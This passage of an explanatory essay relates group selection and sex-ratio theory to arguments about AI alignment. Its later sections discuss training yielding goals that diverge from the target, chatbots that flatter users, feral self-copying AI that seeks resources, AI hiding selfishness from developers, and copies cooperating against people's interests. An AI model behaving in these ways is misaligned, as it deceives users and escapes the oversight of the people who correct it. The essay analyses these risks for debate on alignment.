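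These results fit the condition well. The geneticist Sewall Wright approximated *F*<sub>ST</sub> as 1/(1 + 4*Nm*), where *N* is the size of a group and *m* is the share of migrants. The table compares this value with *C*/*B* in each version of the simulation.

| Group size | Cost | Benefit | *C*/*B* | Approximate *F*<sub>ST</sub> | Outcome Yudkowsky reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3% | 100% | 0.03 | 0.048 | Both types persist |
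| 50 | 3% | 100% | 0.03 | 0.024 | Only selfish individuals remain |
| 25 | 6% | 100% | 0.06 | 0.048 | Only selfish individuals remain |
| 25 | 3% | 50% | 0.06 | 0.048 | Selfish individuals take over or form a large majority |

Yudkowsky also reports that groups can have only about five members if altruism lowers the altruist's fitness by more than 10%. With five members, the approximation gives an *F*<sub>ST</sub> of 0.2. He thinks these conditions are implausible for foxes that restrain their breeding. But he says observation did more than mathematics to settle the dispute, because the predators did not restrain their breeding, and predator and prey populations often crash. He admits he has forgotten which species the biologists were arguing about.

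### Wade's beetles

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade produced strong group selection in the laboratory, which seemed unlikely in nature. He started each population of flour beetles with 16 adults and counted the adults 37 days later. In one treatment he started the next round from the populations with the fewest adults, and in another from those with the most. After nine rounds, populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014).

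Yudkowsky writes that the small populations stayed small because the adult beetles "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae", which he calls obvious in retrospect. Eating other beetles' young keeps a population small and benefits the beetle that does it, whereas having fewer young of its own would be a sacrifice.

The results in Wade's 1976 paper are more mixed. On average, adults in the populations selected for small size ate fewer eggs and larvae than adults in the control populations, but the selected populations differed widely. In a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Wade explains that some of the small populations were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others developed more slowly or produced fewer eggs. He attributes the fall in numbers partly to group selection and partly to selection within each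 population. He does not report that the beetles preferred to eat female larvae. Goldsby and colleagues also describe cannibalism as higher under selection for small populations, which does not match the 1976 averages for adults.

The lower fecundity is awkward for Yudkowsky because it looks a lot like the restrained breeding that he says such selection would "of course" not produce. It may not be an adaptation, since harmful genes can become common by chance in populations founded by so few animals. Still, the experiment shows that there were several ways for a population to stay small, and that someone who expected only restraint would have missed the others. That is enough to support the lesson Yudkowsky draws, but not to show that selection for small groups leads to cannibalism instead of restraint.

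### The lesson and its application to AI

The lesson is to work out what a process selects for before asking what one would like it to produce. Yudkowsky thinks the group selectionists did the reverse. They liked the idea of predators living in harmony with their prey, looked for a mechanism that could bring it about, and stopped when they found group selection, without asking what else selection among groups might favor.

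Yudkowsky quotes nothing from the early group selectionists' work to support this account of their motives. One commenter suggested that they may have started from the observation that humans, elephants and lions have few young at a time. Yudkowsky notes in the post that individual selection can explain such small broods, because a bird may leave more surviving young from four large eggs than from eight small ones. But if the early group selectionists misread real evidence of this kind, their mistake is weaker evidence of wishful thinking.

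In August 2008, Yudkowsky's *Anthropomorphic Optimism* proposed a reason why nobody had predicted cannibalism. A tribe that expects a food shortage might agree to have only one child per couple, but nobody in it would suggest that everyone have as many children as possible and then eat one another's daughters. He argues that people search for plans efficiently, without considering most of those they would dislike. So when they predict what evolution will do, they choose among options that already appeal to them, although evolution does not rank outcomes by human preferences.

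In the post, Yudkowsky discusses Unfriendly AI, his term for advanced AI with goals that are bad for people. In his experience, people who base predictions on the assumption that an AI would think as they do rarely give up those predictions when they learn that it need not. They look for a new reason why any AI would have to reach the same conclusions.

One reader found the post terrifying because everyone seemed prone to the mistake. Yudkowsky answered that "somehow, bridges stay up", and that the remedy was a mathematics of friendly AI that could make precise predictions. He thought vague arguments that a particular AI design would be friendly could be thrown out. Another reader, J Thomas, objected that Yudkowsky had been too optimistic about humans, since people short of resources have often enslaved their neighbors and prevented them from having children. Yudkowsky replied that he had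 not meant that no human would think of cannibalism, only that it would not occur to his readers and had not occurred to the group selectionists. His reply makes the error depend partly on culture and experience, and makes it less a general fact about how human brains search for plans.

Yudkowsky makes the comparison with AI explicitly in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He recalls that many early biologists expected natural selection to produce pleasant results and thought up elaborate reasons why it would. Their predictions failed because natural selection does not work backward from a pleasant result to a way of achieving it. He warns against inventing similar reasons why powerful optimization processes in general would be friendly. He argues that people need to choose a particular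 AI design that they have good grounds to expect will be beneficial. He compares this to an engineer who makes sure a bridge will stand by choosing a design and understanding why it will hold, rather than by arguing that bridges rarely fall.

The biological cases support the warning against unfounded optimism. They don't show that an AI will be harmful, because a pessimist can also predict an outcome without working out what the process selects for. The claim that an AI will be harmful needs a further premise, such as Yudkowsky's view that only a small fraction of possible minds would be good for people.

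### The objection that his target was out of date

Several readers of *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* complained that Yudkowsky had attacked a theory that biologists no longer held. Barkley Rosser, an economist and journal editor, agreed that Williams had been right to reject Wynne-Edwards's version in 1966, but pointed to later work, including a special issue he had edited in 2004, that set out the conditions under which selection among groups can prevail. Another reader asked why Yudkowsky had not addressed current claims. LessWrong's wiki page *Group Selection* describes group selectionism as a "historical fiasco", but Phil Goetz added a section with a contrary view.

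Yudkowsky replied that his post already acknowledged the revival. He had written that any population with a neighborhood structure has some group selection and that calculations that ignore it will be wrong. He also accepted that experimenters can produce group selection in a laboratory. He said that Price's equation is true by definition, so the question is whether group selection pressures in nature are large enough to compete with individual selection.

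The reply is fair for *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, which is about a historical mistake. It works less well for *Evolving to Extinction*, where Yudkowsky uses human births as evidence about the strength of group selection but leaves out the female-biased wasps, the best-known case in which the sex ratio suggests that group selection is strong. The laboratory evidence is also stronger than readers of the two posts might guess. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* recounts that Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, reviewed the experiments and concluded that group selection had been effective in every one. In experiments like Wade's, though, the researcher decides which groups reproduce, so the results don't show how strong group selection is in the wild.

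## The argument over evolution and AI training since 2020

In 2008, Yudkowsky warned people not to expect an optimization process to produce what they would like. Most of the debate since 2020 has been about a different argument, on the goals of whatever the process produces. Evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, their success in passing on genes directly and through relatives, yet humans don't try to maximize it. Likewise, an AI system trained to do well on some measure may not end up trying to do well on it.

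The sex ratio is only an indirect test of this argument, because selection acts on the mix of sons and daughters whether or not a mother has any goals. It can still be used to test the premise that evolution had one fixed target, and it helps show which kinds of AI training could set individual gain against collective benefit.

### The argument from inclusive genetic fitness

Developers train most current AI models by gradient descent. A loss function measures how badly the model is doing, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to lower the loss. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky writes that even hard training on an exact loss function doesn't give an AI the lasting goal of minimizing that loss. He cites humans as evidence, calling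 them "the only case we know about" in which an optimization process produced general intelligence.

He also explains why abilities might carry over to new situations better than goals do. Training can correct a false belief because it leads to wrong predictions, but nothing corrects a goal that matches the intended one in every training case and differs elsewhere. In his account, human behavior diverged from what would increase genetic fitness late and quickly, when contraception and many other technologies arrived almost together.

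Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares repeat the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, uses squirrels to explain how such a gap arises. A squirrel that hoarded nuts to pass on its genes would need to understand winter, food and mating. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before any squirrel could have evolved a brain capable of that, so selection favored a simple urge to hoard. The economist Robin Hanson summarizes the book's argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) as the claim that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances.

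The supplement gives chatbots that flatter their users as a present-day example. Their developers wanted them to help, but the models seem to have acquired an urge to flatter. This is direct evidence that training can produce unwanted drives. It is weaker evidence that a model would depart from a well-chosen target because, according to the supplement, training often rewarded flattery, which makes the example partly a case of rewarding the wrong thing.

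The post *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* separates two easily confused claims. The first is that humans regularly trade off genetic fitness against other things they value. The second is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value genetic fitness. Few critics deny the first claim. Supporting the second requires an estimate of how far an AI's goals would diverge, and it is much less clear whether evolution can provide one.

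*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, posted by peralice in January 2026, argues that conclusions about evolution can't be applied to AI training. Evolution selects genomes, and each brain then develops from a genome through years of experience. Probably no genome of reasonable size could ensure that every adult, in any environment, wants something as abstract as genetic fitness. Training adjusts the parameters of the finished system, which is more like adjusting a brain directly. The nearest thing to a genome in AI is the design of the network and its training settings, and nobody expects those alone to give a model its goals.

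This is a good objection to using humans as a measure of how hard the problem is. It is weaker against the possibility of a mismatch, which peralice accepts. One commenter replied that the underlying argument doesn't need evolution. Since a low loss doesn't show how a model achieves it, the commenter argued, one can't confidently infer what the model will do in unfamiliar situations without studying it further. Peralice would rather rely on evidence from trained models than on analogies. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a November 2025 reply to the book, similarly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares present no theory that data could refute.

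### Whether evolution has a fixed target

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala objects to the premise that evolution optimized humans for fitness. Sotala imagines breeding moths for a light color. The allele for lightness rises from 60% to 67.5% of the gene pool in one generation, because each light allele leaves 45 copies on average and each dark allele leaves 32.5. These figures are the alleles' fitnesses. They measure how strongly the breeder favors light moths, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming at fitness.

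Birds eat the peppered moths that are easiest to see, so dark moths became common in England when factory soot hid them better, and light ones returned when the air became cleaner. Sotala concludes that evolution selects for a shifting series of traits that are "in an important sense chosen at random", whereas a developer can keep rewarding the same thing. Humans were selected for wanting sex, children and much else, and they mostly still want those things. If the comparison with AI holds, a system trained consistently on human values might keep them better than humans keep theirs.

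Some of Sotala's examples, taken from a textbook, involve frequency-dependent selection. Bushes that evolve trunks shade their neighbors and spread, but once every plant is a tree, they all produce less fruit than the bushes did. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote kill their competitors. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes resources, so selection removes first the toxin and then the antidote, and a toxin-maker can invade again. Sotala does not mention the sex ratio, which is a simpler case of frequency-dependent selection.

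A commenter accepted most of the biology but thought AI training can work the same way. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned partly by playing against versions of itself. A tactic that beats weak players earns rewards early in training but stops earning them when opponents learn to counter it. Sotala answered that AlphaGo is rewarded for winning throughout, and that the bacteria seemed more like a program rewarded first for winning and later for losing.

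The sex ratio is evidence for the commenter's view on this point. Selection favors an allele for having sons when males are scarce, has no effect on it when half of all offspring are male, and works against it when males are common. In all three cases, alleles spread by the same rule, becoming more common if their carriers contribute more than average to the next generation. Having sons is like a tactic in Go, and contributing descendants is like winning. The reversal is not random, because the allele's own spread causes it at a point that can be calculated.

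Selection can also favor a single rule for changing conditions. A female *Nasonia* wasp produces few sons when she is alone on a host and more when other females are there. Selection that appears to favor two different sex ratios also favors one way of adjusting the ratio.

But a fixed rule doesn't mean that some measure of success keeps improving. Relative fitness averages one in every generation by definition, just as a program that plays against copies of itself wins half of its decided games however good it becomes. Absolute fitness can fall. In the example based on Düsing's count, a hundred mothers went from having 1,200 grandchildren to having 800 as the tendency to have sons spread. Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, write the change in a population's average fitness as

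d*W̄*/d*t* = *V*<sub>A</sub> + E(δ*W*).

*V*<sub>A</sub> is the heritable variation in fitness, which is never negative. The second term is the average effect of the changing frequencies on fitness, and it can be negative and larger in magnitude than the first.

One of their examples can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose that type B always has a fitness of 0.8 and type A has a fitness of 1 − 0.4*p*, where *p* is the share of type A in the population. Type A starts out rare and spreads until *p* reaches 0.5, because until then it is fitter than B. Average fitness rises from 0.8 to a peak of 0.825 when *p* is 0.25, then falls back to 0.8 as A continues to spread. Such declines in growth need not last, because a population that persists at a stable size must on average replace itself, but its stable size can be smaller than before.

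*AGI Ruin* describes early humans as "optimized very strictly around this one thing and nothing else". This fairly describes the rule by which alleles spread, but it is misleading if it suggests a loss that falls steadily during training. Even with that correction, what the rule favored still differs from what people want.

Sotala later separated a weak and a strong form of the argument. Sotala accepts the weak form, which is that a drive can persist when its consequences change, so training an AI to pursue a goal in one setting does not ensure that it will pursue that goal in another. The strong form is that human history gives good reason to expect an AI's behavior to become almost unrecognizable. Sotala counters that people limited their families long before modern contraception. During one study of the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. In a 2022 study,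 only 22% of the people polled neither had nor wanted children.

The commenter replied that the argument needed only the weak form. The weak form is enough to show that good behavior in training doesn't guarantee good behavior afterwards. It doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe, and the human case alone can't either.

### The number of gene copies or their share

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, draws the opposite lesson from the human case. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's term for a point at which an AI's abilities increase suddenly and its good behavior fails to keep up. Cannell measures a species' success by the number of copies of its genes, and he estimates that humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence usually led brains to pursue something other than what evolution favors,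 he would expect to find the remains of other species that became too intelligent to reproduce, but he knows of none.

The commenter TekhneMakre replied that evolution favors genes that increase their relative frequency, regardless of what happens to the total number of copies. Suppose gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects. Gene A replaces gene B, even if the species dies out as a result. TekhneMakre added that this depends on the environment supporting only a fixed number of individuals, and that selection comes closer to maximizing the number of copies while a population is free to grow. The sex ratio suggests that this concession was unnecessary, because in the example with 1,200 grandchildren the tendency to have sons spreads even though the population is growing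 fast.

Another reader objected that, by this measure, a gene that drove its species extinct would count as a success. People who replied asked by what standard this was a failure, and cited Yudkowsky's *Evolving to Extinction* on genes that spread at their species' expense. Hamilton's mutant Y chromosome is such a gene. The reader still thought the measure was wrong, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would get a perfect score if all ten carried it.

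Cannell thought the exact measure didn't matter, because humans are not an evolutionary failure on any reasonable one. He also argued that selection acts at many levels, so genes that harm their group or species can lose in the long run, and that organisms have evolved defenses against such genes. His critics answered that nearly all selection is among genes within a species. The sex ratio in large, freely mating populations supports the critics, but the wasps with few sons suggest that selection at higher levels can matter too.

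Even if Cannell is right about humans, his result is hard to apply to a single AI system. He says that the mechanisms that keep behavior in line with reproduction can fail in most individuals without harming the species. The species is unharmed because other individuals reproduce in their place. If one AI system became powerful enough to decide the outcome for everyone, there might be no others to make up for its failure.

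### One model trained on a fixed loss

With a single model and a fixed loss, ordinary training contains no competition like that between alleles. Each parameter changes according to its effect on the same number. If the loss is *L* and the step size is *η*, a small step of gradient descent changes the loss by approximately

Δ*L* ≈ −*η*|∇*L*|²,

where ∇*L* is the list of each parameter's effects on the loss. Training on random samples of data adds noise, but there is no counterpart to the second term in Svensson and Connallon's equation, because the loss function does not depend on how common some type of model has become. A parameter gains nothing by making the other parameters do worse.

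If the loss measured a collective benefit well, individual gain therefore couldn't undermine that benefit in the way that the individual advantage of producing sons slows population growth. The result could still be bad, because the loss may measure the wrong thing or the model may achieve a low loss through behavior that fails outside training.

Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, has suggested a possible exception. Part of a model might persist because it resists changes from training, much as a segregation distorter persists by biasing the normally fair division of chromosomes among eggs or sperm. She expects this to be more likely if training updates don't fully reach that part, or if disturbing it makes the whole model perform worse. In animals and plants, recombination reshuffles the parents' genes each generation. An allele may therefore be separated from the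 alleles around it, so it usually does best by contributing to a healthy organism. She notes that gradient descent has no direct counterpart to recombination.

Elmore offers the comparison as speculation, and it has an important gap because a distorter spreads by displacing its rivals, whereas the resistant part of a model would only stay where it is. Recombination matters so much in organisms because alleles compete for places in the next generation. Gradient descent has no such competition, so its lack of recombination is less worrying than it first appears.

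### Agents trained against each other

When several agents learn together, the reward for an action can depend on what the others do. In many situations the agents can lose a collective benefit, but not in Go, where one player's win is the other's loss.

Suppose ten agents share a resource, and an aggressive action earns an agent 2 points but takes half a point from each of the ten, including itself. The agent gains a net 1.5 points whatever the others do. If all ten act aggressively, each gains 2 points and loses 5, ending up 3 points worse off. Training each agent on its own score would favor aggression, as selection favors gene A. With the sex ratio, by contrast, the advantage of having sons disappears once half of all offspring are male.

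Developers can change the outcome by changing the reward. Each aggressive action lowers the group's total by 3 points, so training on the total would discourage it. Developers can also use an intermediate reward, such as each agent's own score plus a fraction *w* of the other agents' scores. An aggressive action then changes the agent's reward by 1.5 − 4.5*w*, which is negative when *w* is greater than 1/3. The fraction plays the same part as wasps' relatedness in the theory of local mate competition, except that developers can choose it.

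### AI systems that are copied and compete

The sex ratio is most directly relevant to populations of AI systems in which the more successful ones are copied more often. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that competition among companies and armed forces would put AI systems under natural selection and make them selfish and power-seeking. Boudry and Friederich agree in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development meets Richard Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection: systems vary, some survive and multiply more than others, and their traits carry over to their successors. But dog breeding also meets these conditions, and it has produced many gentle and obedient animals.

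On their account, the most important factor is who controls reproduction. Selfishness tends to spread under blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants multiply. Breeders can select for docility, or for aggression, as they did with fighting dogs. AI developers also borrow from one another's systems and redesign them in large steps, which makes AI development even less like ordinary evolution. The post *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, also compares training to selective breeding.

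Control over reproduction can give a cattle herd the benefit of having few males, which selection among freely breeding cattle would not provide. About half of all calves are male, but a farmer lets only a few bulls breed and uses most of the land and feed for cows. This doesn't change the ratio at birth, so a herd that went wild would soon have many adult bulls again.

Competition in a market is harder to classify, because people choose the products but nobody chooses the overall result. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying has become much safer in a competitive industry, partly because passengers care about safety. That example works well because passengers bear much of the risk themselves. A company that uses an AI agent to benefit itself by harming others may bear little of that harm. Every buyer could then have a reason to choose such agents, even though all of them would be better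 off if nobody did. Consumer preferences won't prevent this, so preventing it depends largely on the regulation and liability laws that Boudry and Friederich also mention.

They consider the objection that an AI might understand how people were selecting it and hide its selfishness. They reply that this presupposes a selfish AI, and that a Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This answers Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but they leave aside ways a deceptive AI could arise without natural selection.

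Boudry and Friederich do accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision, varying, and competing for money and computing power. Selection would then favor systems that preserve themselves and acquire resources. It could favor what benefits individual systems over what benefits them collectively, much as it does with the sex ratio, unless the systems were intelligent enough to plan their own evolution, which Boudry and Friederich think possible.

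In the theory of local mate competition, the conflict between a mother's interests and her group's disappears as relatedness within the group approaches one. Groups of identical AI copies might similarly evolve to cooperate closely with one another. This cooperation would serve the copies and need not benefit people.
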